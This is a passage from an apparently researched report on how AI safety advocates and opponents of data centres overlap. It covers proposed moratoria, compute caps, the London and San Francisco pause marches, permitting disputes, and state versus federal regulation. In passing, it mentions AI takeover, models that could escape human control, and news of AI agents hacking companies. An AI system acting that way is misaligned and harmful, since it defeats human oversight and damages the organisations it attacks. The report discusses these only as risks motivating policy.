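These delays are longer than Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours, which on the same assumptions would correspond to losing only 50 to 100 megawatts, or one fairly small data centre. He may have been thinking of a state with little construction, or have thought that progress depends much less on new compute. If half of all progress came from better methods that needed no extra compute, every delay in the table would halve. The delays in the table are also closer to upper limits than forecasts, because the calculation treats all the lost capacity as AI capacity and leaves out companies' ability to protect training by cutting inference.

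By this calculation, the effect of a ban in one state depends heavily on which state it is. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN report that Texas accounts for a quarter of the planned AI construction in the United States. A strict ban there might cause a delay of weeks, whereas a ban in most other states would cause a delay of days or hours. Even a 40-day delay would be a modest result for such a large political effort, unless somebody used the time to make AI safer.

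Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that research on more capable models be capped at 15% of the total. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. This estimate is also rough and comes from people who favour the policy, and they say a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. But the cap would directly limit the research they fear. It would also leave companies with more compute for their customers, whereas a construction ban would leave them with less. The cap would not help residents living beside a proposed data centre.

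### A national halt with export controls

Several of these objections are weaker against a national moratorium on building data centres. A developer could no longer move to the next county, and export controls would make it harder to move abroad. Masley expects little from state bans, but he says a national moratorium with strict export controls is the main way he could turn out to be badly wrong about the backlash. He considers such a policy "within the window of possibly good governance of AI".

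Purser, writing in Asterisk, is more sceptical of the bill. She calls it a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to pause progress in AI capabilities. She contrasts data centres with nuclear weapons, which depend on rare materials that governments can control. Data centres need land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips, and only the chips are easy to restrict. She argues that companies would build in countries with weaker environmental standards, and that the United States would lose the influence it gets from having data centres on its territory.

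A critic replied below the essay that this argument "just doesn't make sense" once the bill includes export controls. In Asterisk's record of the exchange, the critic called the Sanders bill the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office is offering. Purser had also warned that long-lasting export controls push countries such as China to improve their own chips. The critic answered that China was already trying as hard as it could, and that experts thought it was still years from catching up.

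Purser conceded that the bill was the closest available thing to a pause, and that if it could pass, it would slow AI development at least marginally. But she asked why the United States should use its temporary advantage in chips to make other countries adopt American labour and environmental policies. She would rather use export controls separately, for AI safety. The critic pointed out that the bill's conditions for exports list AI safety and existential risk first. By the end they disagreed less about whether a national halt would work than about whether it should come with so many other demands.

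The usual objection in Washington is that a halt would let China win. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has time to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China's compute doubled every ten months while America's stood still, China would need about 32 months to catch up, and longer if export controls were effective. But Parrack defends slower development of frontier models, which would leave the American advantage in compute intact. A halt to construction would erode that advantage, so the argument supports a cap like Larsen and Dean's better than it supports the Sanders bill.

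An American slowdown might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and could steal American methods or the models themselves. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Blocking data centres would have this effect only if it slowed American research, and companies that already have plenty of chips could keep improving their models for some time.

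Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, objects in *Press Play To Continue* that the strong version of the policy is not the one that would pass. Environmental groups, unions and opponents of big technology companies all have more members and lobbyists than AI safety advocates do, and most of them would have what they wanted once American construction stopped. Leicht argues that in the final negotiations, with a majority ready to vote and an election approaching, few politicians would delay the bill to secure export controls or limits on companies' internal use of AI.

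Leicht thinks that weaker version would be worse than nothing, because compute, money and talent would gather in another country, perhaps outside any democracy, and restart the same progress. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to sign could become a haven for AI companies, and Leicht doubts that the United States has enough influence to get every country to sign. These are political judgements, and the claim that a weak pause is worse than none depends on how quickly the industry could re-establish itself abroad. The prediction about bargaining has held up better. For example, Josh Hawley's call for a national moratorium included no condition about AI safety.

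Some AI safety advocates also worry that a halt would create what they call an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the halt, and chipmakers and energy companies could prepare for it to end. Companies might then add a lot of compute at once and produce much more dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them. Leicht argues that there is little overhang now because companies already use nearly all the compute they can get, which makes progress more gradual. A halt would be worth the risk only if people used the time well. Brookings likewise expects local moratoria to achieve little unless officials use them to gather data, improve transparency and work with residents and industry.

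### Credit, bargaining power and public opinion

Many people who doubt that a moratorium would slow AI much still have strong views about its political effects. Masley fears that a moratorium would crowd out rules for the models themselves. He assumes that public attention is limited and that voters will not distinguish between the two policies. His only evidence is political commentary that treats a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and he says he really does not know whether he is right.

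New York is an early counterexample to Masley's fear. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models, in December 2025, and imposed her moratorium on data centres seven months later. But because the law on models came first, a fairer test would be a state that adopted a moratorium and then had to decide whether to regulate models as well.

Some on the left share the concern that the easier policy will replace the harder one. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres "a tempting shortcut" and argues that the real task is to create democratic oversight of how AI develops. Purser wants Congress to protect employees who report dangers and to give an AI safety institute the power to evaluate frontier models. A legislature could do both and also pass a moratorium, so the objection is strongest where time and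 political goodwill are short.

The opposite view is that a moratorium would make such rules easier to win. AI companies might spend years resisting a law on testing models if they could keep building data centres, but they would have a reason to support it if they could not build until it passed. Understanding AI describes the Sanders bill as a way to give local opponents of data centres the pause they want, and to give advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labour rights leverage over what comes next.

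Pressure over data centres has won concessions from companies. In January 2026 President Trump said that technology companies should not leave Americans to pay for data centres' power, and within about a day Microsoft announced a five-point plan to reduce its data centres' impact on communities, as Gizmodo reports. The plan dealt with local effects because those were what people were complaining about. Although it is good evidence that companies will bargain, it gives little reason to think they will bargain over their models. AI safety advocates would probably have to include their own conditions in the demands from the start.

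A few people have suggested adding AI safety rules to local bans on data centres. An advocate might ask a county commissioner who is drafting a ban to add a clause forbidding companies to release untested models in the county. The county probably could not enforce the clause, but it would make people ask what an untested model is. A statewide ballot measure could raise that question with millions of voters, even if it failed. The commissioner, however, might reasonably wonder what the county would gain from a clause that could get it sued.

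The bill has little chance of passing, and Purser writes that with a "messaging" bill of this kind, "the second-order effects of a bill are the effects". She finds them hard to predict. One of her readers thought they would be good, because people worried about water or jobs would hear about AI risk from a politician who took their own concerns seriously, and might come to see the issues as related. The reader compared this with the American campaign for more housing, which includes property developers, libertarians and socialists who otherwise dislike one another. Some AI safety advocates who oppose a moratorium hoped that the bill would make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail. Several of them also feared that it would make AI safety look like a left-wing cause.

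David Karpf, in *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever for AI Backlash*, uses nearly the same metaphor as Purser but reaches a more favourable conclusion. He calls data centre activism "a bankshot" that could upset the status quo and have a lasting effect on the digital future. He would not rank data centres' energy use among his ten greatest concerns about AI, and he considers local fights over contracts "an imperfect vessel" for the wider backlash. But they give people a decision they can influence. It is unclear whether blocking a data centre leads people on to anything larger. In Howell Township, the developer withdrew its project, and residents who had come out to stop it no longer had an immediate reason to attend meetings.

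Leicht does not expect the bill to help even as a radical opening demand. Such a demand can make a moderate proposal look reasonable, but only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing. Climate policy usually has such moderates, and almost any measure that cuts emissions is useful to a climate activist. Leicht sees no such moderates on AI. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the Sanders bill within hours, in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht also predicts that any moderates who did borrow from the bill would take the popular concern about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

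Leicht proved partly wrong over the rest of 2026, as milder versions did appear, including Hochul's one-year order in New York, Raphael Warnock's proposal for Georgia and Hawley's bill. Local campaigns and rising electricity bills may explain these better than anything Sanders did. But none of them dealt with the safety of AI models. This is close to the loss Leicht predicted, though Leicht had expected the focus to be on jobs rather than electricity bills and local harms.

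### Whether scattered data centres are harder to monitor

Any future agreement to limit frontier training would need inspectors who knew where it was happening. Masley considers it lucky that training currently requires a few gigantic campuses that give off huge amounts of heat. If opposition made large campuses too difficult to build, companies might spread the same computing across many smaller buildings, or eventually put it in orbit, making it harder for governments to track.

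Outsiders can already learn a lot about the large sites. Epoch AI's public database covers 86 of them, which together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. An inspector with legal powers could learn much more, such as whether a site's computers are training a model or answering questions, which its size and power supply do not show. The database does not cover the other 56% of compute, so monitoring has large gaps even if no one is trying to hide.

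Some rules could encourage companies to build smaller. For example, a developer could stay under New York's 50-megawatt threshold by proposing several 45-megawatt data centres. The Sanders bill would make this harder by counting adjoining sites under common ownership as one. But it would not stop a company from spreading small, air-cooled sites across different towns if regulators decided that none ran AI "at scale". Splitting a training run between distant sites slows it down, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

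Companies show little sign of spreading their training across many sites. The largest site keeps getting larger, and the pressure to use more chips together has outweighed local opposition. Construction abroad is a more immediate problem for monitoring. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was building a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Satellites can easily spot a site that size, but American inspectors could enter it only with the Emirati government's permission.

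## Joint protests and the strains within them

People from both movements have already protested together. The best-documented case is a march in London on 28 February 2026, which PauseAI UK organised with a new group called Pull the Plug. The marchers went from OpenAI's office to those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, all near King's Cross, and finished at a church in Bloomsbury.

### Who marched

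Pull the Plug's founders came from outside the AI safety movement. Frieda Lurken had co-founded the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson had been a story editor in the film industry. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, they set up the campaign at the end of 2025 and meant it to be a popular movement. Two smaller groups also took part: Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes.

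The organisers also had the support of Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that was coordinating demonstrations against data centres around the UK that weekend.

Transformer estimated that about 300 people were at the march at its peak. Pull the Plug claimed 500, but for the whole day, including a discussion after the march, so both figures could be right. The independent outlet Real Media counted "a couple of hundred". A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) gives a figure of "thousands", far above every other estimate. Even 300 is tiny for a London march, but PauseAI's protest there the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen.

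Many of the marchers who spoke to Transformer's reporter brought up data centres and water. One of the speakers, the philosopher Tom Stoneham, compared Britain's peak electricity use that February, 45 gigawatts, with the 50 gigawatts that developers wanted for about 140 new data centres. The developers are unlikely to build everything they asked for.

The Extinction Rebellion volunteer found that the environment was also the easiest subject to start with. When a passer-by asked about her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare, surveillance and powerful systems that nobody could properly govern. These seemed hard to explain to a stranger during a march, so she began with the energy and water that data centres use.

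### A general call and two separate demands

Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". An illustrator who objected to AI companies copying her work and someone who feared extinction could both agree with that, and Fournes did not ask them to agree on what should slow down or for how long.

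The two main groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, kept their specific demands separate. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, explained in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that Pull the Plug's organisers had seemed sincere and good to work with, but that PauseAI wanted to keep its message on the risks of future AI. Each group therefore had its own sign-up page and demand. PauseAI also seems to have changed the event's name. Its page was titled "March Against the Machines", the name Pull the Plug used, when 24 people had registered, and "AI Safety March" by the time 92 had.

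The demands on the two groups' pages, PauseAI's and Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines*, were as follows:

| | PauseAI UK | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | The chief executives of AI companies | The British government |
| What they should do | Publicly support a pause "in principle" | Pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions |
| On what terms | Every other developer pauses too, and independent auditors check | Ordinary people decide, with advice from experts |
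| What it should lead to | An international treaty to pause frontier development | Democratic control of how the UK uses AI |

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and recommend what to do. Pull the Plug wants the assemblies' decisions to be binding. The idea comes as much from the climate movement as from people worried about AI, since citizens' assemblies have long been one of Extinction Rebellion's three demands. Transformer points out that earlier campaigns for assemblies have rarely got far.

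The two demands are compatible, but meeting one would not meet the other. PauseAI wants a particular outcome, whereas Pull the Plug wants an assembly, whose decisions nobody can know in advance. The assembly might restrict AI in schools and hospitals but leave frontier research alone, and its decisions would apply only in Britain. A pause would leave today's products on sale and today's data centres running. Neither demand mentioned data centres, although many marchers were worried about them. An assembly could choose to limit them, so environmental campaigners had more to hope for from Pull the Plug's demand than from PauseAI's.

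The groups also divided the speeches among themselves. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, talked about autonomous weapons, which Social Change Lab's research found to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. The groups shared an audience but did not have to endorse one another's speakers.

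After the march, people sat around a dozen or so tables in the church and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. The organisers welcomed respectful disagreement. One person from each table summarised its discussion for the room, and someone then gave an overall summary. At one table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. People at another table said they could all agree on one point, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The overall summary put extinction first in a long list of concerns.

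The discussion gave people with very different fears a reason to stay and talk, but it was a poor demonstration of a citizens' assembly. One marcher objected afterwards that the main point of an assembly is to represent the public, which a group of protesters cannot do. Another commenter replied that such a discussion can still help people understand the issues and get to know each other, which makes them more likely to come back.

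### Two verdicts on the London march

PauseAI UK called the march a great success in bringing together AI ethics and AI safety, which it described as historically opposed. It said the two main groups had turned out in equal numbers. Lurken also saw good points on both sides and thought campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious future ones.

Phil Hazelden, a programmer at his first protest, was much less happy. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), he writes that he expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, and he supported PauseAI's demand. He is otherwise optimistic about AI and considers worries about its water use "dumb". He also thought most of the speeches were dumb, and the march felt to him like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

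Hazelden's examples included a speaker who attacked monopolies and companies' duty to their shareholders, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly or was publicly traded at the time. Another speaker, probably Stoneham, complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, which Hazelden did not see as a problem. He also disliked a chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement.

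Hazelden accepts that groups that disagree deeply should be able to work together on what they agree on. But a protest gets its influence from how many people attend, and he felt his presence had added weight to a message he did not believe. He said he might feel better if journalists reported the march as being about extinction. He would consider going to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised with a group he disliked.

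This is one man's reaction, and he likes technology more than most people who go on marches. It is still useful evidence because Miller had predicted something similar before the march, writing that most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad coalition but have misgivings once they have to work with groups that do not emphasise existential risk. An environmental campaigner might have had the opposite complaint if Hazelden had given a speech on why water use does not matter.

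Hazelden blamed the speakers more than the crowd. He estimated that about half the placards were in PauseAI's colours and a third were Pull the Plug's, so PauseAI's message was at least visible. Another marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters had outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one, which contradicts PauseAI UK's account. Nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers, and some of them must have supported both groups.

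A full-time PauseAI volunteer agreed with much of what Hazelden had written but defended the joint march, saying it was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians, not readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety advocates. The volunteer thought that more people had come and that the message had suffered little. Hazelden's complaint had some effect inside PauseAI UK, where members debated at length whether "techbro" was a helpful word, and opponents of the word appear to have won.

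### The narrower protest in San Francisco

Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race held its protest in San Francisco. It demanded a conditional pause almost the same as the one PauseAI had called for in London, but made no second demand. The planned route went from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then xAI's, with food in a park afterwards.

Its head organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that the main audience was Anthropic's own staff, especially those who had joined because they thought the company would develop AI responsibly. He had tried something similar in September 2025, when he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind to press Google to agree to stop releasing models if everyone else did. Trazzi said support from Google employees had been crucial. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis,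 who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that every company joined, and he answered, "I think so." It is unclear from his answer whether the hunger strike influenced him.

A narrow demand makes sense for this audience. An engineer at Anthropic may be willing to tell a manager that the company should stop if its rivals do, but less willing to stand behind a placard that curses AI altogether. Trazzi also left out the technical details of a pause, which helped people who would have disagreed about them march together. Several speakers went beyond extinction and talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves.

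The narrow demand did not obviously keep the San Francisco crowd small. It was about two thirds the size of London's. The cities are too different for a firm comparison, but both protests were several times larger than earlier ones, and only one relied on a broad coalition.

Some people join a protest because its demand is narrow. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a later Stop the AI Race march on 11 July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), he praises the "elegance" of its demand and writes that he would have stayed away from a march about the vague idea of "AI BAD". Sloan and Hazelden show what a coalition can lose by becoming broader, but not how many people worried about jobs or water would have stayed at home if the London protest had been as narrowly focused as San Francisco's.

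### PauseAI's own case about the environment

PauseAI has made its own environmental argument. Its *Environmental impact of AI* opens with a quotation from Rupert Read, the philosopher and former Extinction Rebellion spokesperson who had accused longtermists of distracting people from the climate emergency. Read warns that robots are "fantastically energy-hungry" and will speed up the damage people are already doing to the Earth.

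PauseAI also describes the electricity and drinking water that data centres use, and the mines, acids and toxic chemicals needed to make their hardware, which wears out in about four years. It argues that AI is worse than cryptocurrency, an earlier technology that used huge amounts of power. In its view, a cryptocurrency boom can collapse because cryptocurrency produces little of value, but AI can automate work, and companies can spend the profits on more factories and data centres, which let them automate still more. This argument assumes that AI works, so it avoids the weakness of environmental arguments that treat the technology as useless.

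PauseAI writes that data centres emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide". The International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI, emit 180 million tonnes a year. At that rate, they would take about eleven years to emit two billion. Masley knew of no AI safety group promoting misleading figures about water, and PauseAI's "billions of liters" is not an exaggeration for the whole industry. But its carbon figure is the kind of mistake he warns could make people trust advocates less.

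PauseAI suggests that its supporters listen to researchers who study the pollution from AI hardware or talk to climate activists about their shared concerns. Its most ambitious suggestion, which it calls a "game changer", is a joint protest at an AI data centre. The London march brought the movements together, but it went to company offices rather than a data centre.

This fits poorly with PauseAI UK's choice to keep its message on future AI. The group does talk about some nearer dangers, such as job losses and autonomous weapons, because it can present them as early stages of a danger that grows with AI's abilities and ends in extinction. Water use is harder to present that way, because a data centre that drains a reservoir does the same harm whether its computers run a harmless chatbot or something that could escape human control. PauseAI UK also expects to grow as AI improves and frightens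 more people, and it worries that diluting its message would draw attention away from the most severe risks. It therefore has less reason than Pull the Plug to make the environment a main part of its campaign.

### Separate marches by the end of the year

In the United States, Stop the AI Race had moved towards a broader coalition by October, joining several environmental groups, including Climate Defenders, as a partner in Irreplaceable's national walkout. Irreplaceable combined the concerns in one slogan, promising that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. KQED reported that Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke at the small rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. The rally drew far fewer people than the narrower protest in March, but the walkout was on a Tuesday and had dozens of other sites.

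The two main partners, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, held separate marches in London. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and of AI researchers' warnings about extinction. PauseAI UK held its own "March Against AI Extinction" on 21 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that about 1,000 people came, but the news agency Anadolu reported only hundreds. Pull the Plug kept the name "March Against the Machines" for its march on 5 December, which Mills says it organised with Extinction Rebellion.

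The February march had not led to a lasting joint campaign. The groups' announcements show no sign of a quarrel, and Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations" worried about AI's effects to join in December. A simpler explanation is that PauseAI UK no longer needed a partner to draw a large crowd. The separate sign-up pages would also have made it easier to split, since each group already had its own list of supporters.

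Pull the Plug's December march had closer links to the environmental movement than the joint march. Extinction Rebellion was now an organiser, and opponents of particular data centres came to speak or march. Hajera, from the campaign group Nijjor Manush, told the rally about a data centre planned for the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane, east London, which she feared would speed up gentrification during a housing crisis. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks plans to build a data centre near Great Torrington. XLinks says its cooling system will not drain local water supplies, but Cheryl, a farmer and councillor, told the newspaper *Socialist Worker* that she was worried about its water use after a hard drought. PauseAI's march had offered these opponents of data centres much less, because a pause in frontier development would not necessarily stop XLinks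 from building.

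## Permits, state powers and talks with AI companies

Some people who fear advanced AI want companies to build more data centres, provided they are in the United States. They conflict with environmental groups because the fastest way to build is to shorten the review and permitting processes that those groups use to stop or change projects.

### The security case for building in the United States

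The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. But the company also needs enormous amounts of electricity, so it would want faster permits even if it weren't worried about safety.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. The company expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. At full power, the 5-gigawatt data centre would use as much electricity as 4.4 million American households. With a handful of companies competing, frontier training alone would need 20 to 25 gigawatts. Advocates of blocking data centres reason from the same link between compute and capability as Anthropic, but conclude that the country should build less.

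One argument for building data centres in America is that it makes AI technology harder to steal. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that developers who cannot get enough power at home may have to move operations overseas, exposing sensitive technology to foreign adversaries. The most sensitive part is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, adds that American intelligence and security agencies can protect data centres better in America.

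Where a training run takes place also affects who can regulate it, because American officials could not inspect a site abroad without the other government's permission. This part of the argument is the most likely to appeal to AI safety advocates who doubt that a moratorium would work.

Anthropic has asked for security rules as well as faster construction. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, lists requests for security standards for computing clusters, technology to protect weights while a model is running, and a study of how to secure highly autonomous models. The submission also asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power by 2027 and faster permits.

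The security argument for building data centres in America holds only if the law requires good security and inspectors enforce it. Otherwise, a data centre in Nevada is not much safer from thieves than one in Norway. In its response to the Trump administration's AI plan, Anthropic applauded the commitment to faster permits but described strict export controls and transparency standards as "crucial next steps". The administration had embraced faster permits, the part that industry wanted most. Anton Leicht predicted a similar outcome for the Sanders bill.

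Advocates of a pause make the more basic objection that guards and encryption can keep a spy from stealing a model but do not make the model's own aims safer. If the main danger is that a company will train a model it cannot control, building a 5-gigawatt campus brings that danger closer, even if the campus is well protected.

### What faster permits would change

Anthropic thinks a frontier data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a site due to open in 2028 would need its main approvals by 2026. Many approvals take longer than that. The company suggested ways for the federal government to shorten or avoid each of them, most without any new law:

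| Obstacle | Typical delay | Anthropic's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| State and local zoning | Several years | Lease land owned by the defense or energy departments, where zoning rules do not apply |
| Federal environmental review | Sometimes years | Study data centres' general effects in advance, and exempt some kinds of project |
| State approval of power lines | More than ten years on average to complete a new line | Let the energy department approve lines instead |
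| Connecting a power plant to the grid | Four to six years | Help utilities speed up, and require a connection if national security demands it |

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's likely environmental effects before approving it. The agency must describe any harm, but the act does not usually forbid harmful projects. Opponents can sue if the agency does the review badly. Anthropic wanted agencies to reuse earlier studies, create national security exemptions, and work with Congress on a narrow exemption for data centres on federal sites. It also suggested exploring whether existing exemptions in the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act could apply.

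The plan also allows for clean energy. Anthropic expected solar power, batteries and geothermal energy to be among the cheapest sources for training sites until advanced nuclear reactors are ready. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, has already studied the effects of solar projects on more than 30 million acres. Anthropic also wanted developers to choose sites without wetlands or endangered species, and to pay for new power lines themselves.

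However, it opposed any limit on which energy sources developers could use, and asked for faster permits for natural gas, nuclear and geothermal plants. The choice of fuel greatly affects emissions. The International Energy Agency projects that gas will supply 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030. At that share, 50 gigawatts of data centres running constantly at full power would emit about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than half of what all the world's data centres emit now.

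The Institute for Progress points out that AI chips cost far more than the electricity to run them. A company therefore loses more money by leaving its chips idle than by paying a high price for power, which helps explain why developers install gas turbines when they cannot get a grid connection. For the same reason, they could afford to pay extra for clean power if they could get it as quickly.

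In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use water-efficient cooling, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic commits to 100% funding for AI-driven grid upgrades* (2026). The commitments cover data centres that it develops with partners for its own use. For capacity that it leases in existing data centres, the company was still looking for ways to deal with the effect on prices. Leased capacity is a large exception for any AI company that rents much of its compute.

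### Public land and the permitting bill

Anthropic recommends building on federal land because it avoids state and local land use permits, which the company called "an obstacle that commonly foils energy projects". Environmental groups object for the same reason, because they value permits as a way to stop projects. In November 2026 more than 160 groups asked Congress to keep AI data centres off public lands. *160+ Groups to Congress* (Gladstone, 2026) quotes the complaint that technology companies see these lands "as a way around growing opposition". Two weeks later, 115 groups called for a moratorium on public lands in response to plans that already covered thousands of acres, Common Dreams reported.

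Federal sites can be far from any town, and Anthropic expects remote sites to affect fewer people. Using them could spare a place like Howell Township. But land with few residents may still matter to Tribes, hikers or wildlife, and the people who care about it would have fewer ways to object.

A larger fight is over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an energy permitting bill that the Senate voted in November to debate. In a letter to Congress on 13 October, 185 organisations opposed the bill. The Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) describes them as community, labour, climate and environmental justice organisations. Camden Weber, who works on energy policy at the centre, called the bill "a golden ticket for huge AI data centers and tech billionaires".

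The letter, NYPIRG's *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), objects mainly to gas. Utilities like gas plants because they are quick to build and profitable, and the groups expect faster permits to produce more of them. According to the letter, gas capacity under development for data centres rose from about 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than 189. Developers will probably build much less, as the International Energy Agency expects at most 27 gigawatts at data centre sites by 2030. The letter also cites a forecast that data centres could raise gas use in American power generation by more than half by 2035.

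Under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state or Tribe can refuse to certify a federally approved project, such as a pipeline, if it would harm its waters. The groups also object that the bill would weaken this power, narrow federal reviews and make it harder to challenge projects in court.

Other environmentalists support the bill because clean energy needs permits too. A rule that lets residents delay a gas pipeline for five years can also let them delay a power line from a wind farm. Heatmap says the bill would help data centres but would not be an unqualified gift to them. One of the bill's main policies would require utilities and grid operators to plan and build a much larger grid, which would benefit electric cars and heat pumps as well as data centres.

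Two of the Senate's strongest environmental advocates negotiated the bill, according to a POLITICO report that the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition reposted as *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (2026). The resulting split resembles the one over moratoria. The bill's supporters think climate policy now depends on building things quickly, while the 185 groups doubt that the bill would speed up clean energy at all, and neither argument depends on what AI models can do.

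### Who may regulate AI models

The fight over permits is partly about whether the federal government can override the states, and AI safety advocates have had a similar fight over laws on AI itself. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state or local law on the same matter, matters to these advocates because some states, such as New York with its RAISE Act, have acted sooner than Congress.

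In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. CNN reported that 141 organisations had signed a letter against the ban, including unions, civil rights groups and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. The Future of Life Institute also opposed it. The two movements were therefore on the same side, although Amazon Employees for Climate Justice is a group of technology workers, not a major environmental organisation like the Sierra Club. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

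Anthropic also opposed it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument". The company preferred a national standard but did not want to stop states from acting until one existed.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, seeking to add it to the annual defence bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws, but not state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general changes to permits.

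The order therefore threatened the rules that AI safety advocates care about most and largely spared the ones that environmental groups use. Anthropic, by contrast, defended the states' power to regulate models in 2025 but proposed ways around their power over where data centres and power lines go. An environmental group and an AI safety group can therefore both say that they defend the states against the federal government without defending any of the same laws.

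By October 2026 Anthropic was prepared to accept some preemption of state laws in exchange for federal rules. POLITICO published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

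A court needs evidence, and the clearest evidence that a model is about to cause a catastrophe may come too late to prevent one. So a state law with weaker penalties but duties that apply earlier, such as publishing a safety plan, could do more good than a federal power that officials can rarely use. Whether the draft would override such laws depends on the passage Anthropic promised to rewrite.

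### Who may refuse a data centre

The industry has taken a softer approach to laws on siting. In September 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, its data centre operator QTS and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined several unions to found the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance will begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). It wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centres in 2027, and hopes the officials will then see no need for a moratorium. Nichols describes no attempt to override the states through Congress.

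One of its advertisements appeals directly to Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had stopped approving new grid connections for data centres the month before. The narrator says that Texas can protect "what matters" and build "what's next". The group's polling helps to explain this approach. In Ohio, 67% of respondents had an unfavourable view of data centres and 18% a favourable one, but the numbers reversed if the data centres pledged to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and pay taxes. A county would still have to find a way to enforce such a pledge.

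The unions' support matters more to this coalition than their money. American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) presents itself as the first nationwide coalition of labour and business on the subject, and its members include the unions of electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and sheet metal workers, who would build the data centres. Kenneth Cooper, the president of the electricians' union, said that blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs". The Sanders bill would make union jobs a condition for resuming construction, but unions that already have the work would gain little from halting it first.

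States could also override their own towns, as several have done to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers this unlikely for data centres because they are so unpopular. New flats benefit the people who will live in them, but a data centre mostly benefits users and shareholders elsewhere, so a governor who forces one on a town can point to fewer voters who gain from it.

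AI safety advocates have no obvious side in these disputes, because neither the alliance's standards nor one state's moratorium would have much effect on the models OpenAI trains.

### The Responsible Data Center Collaborative

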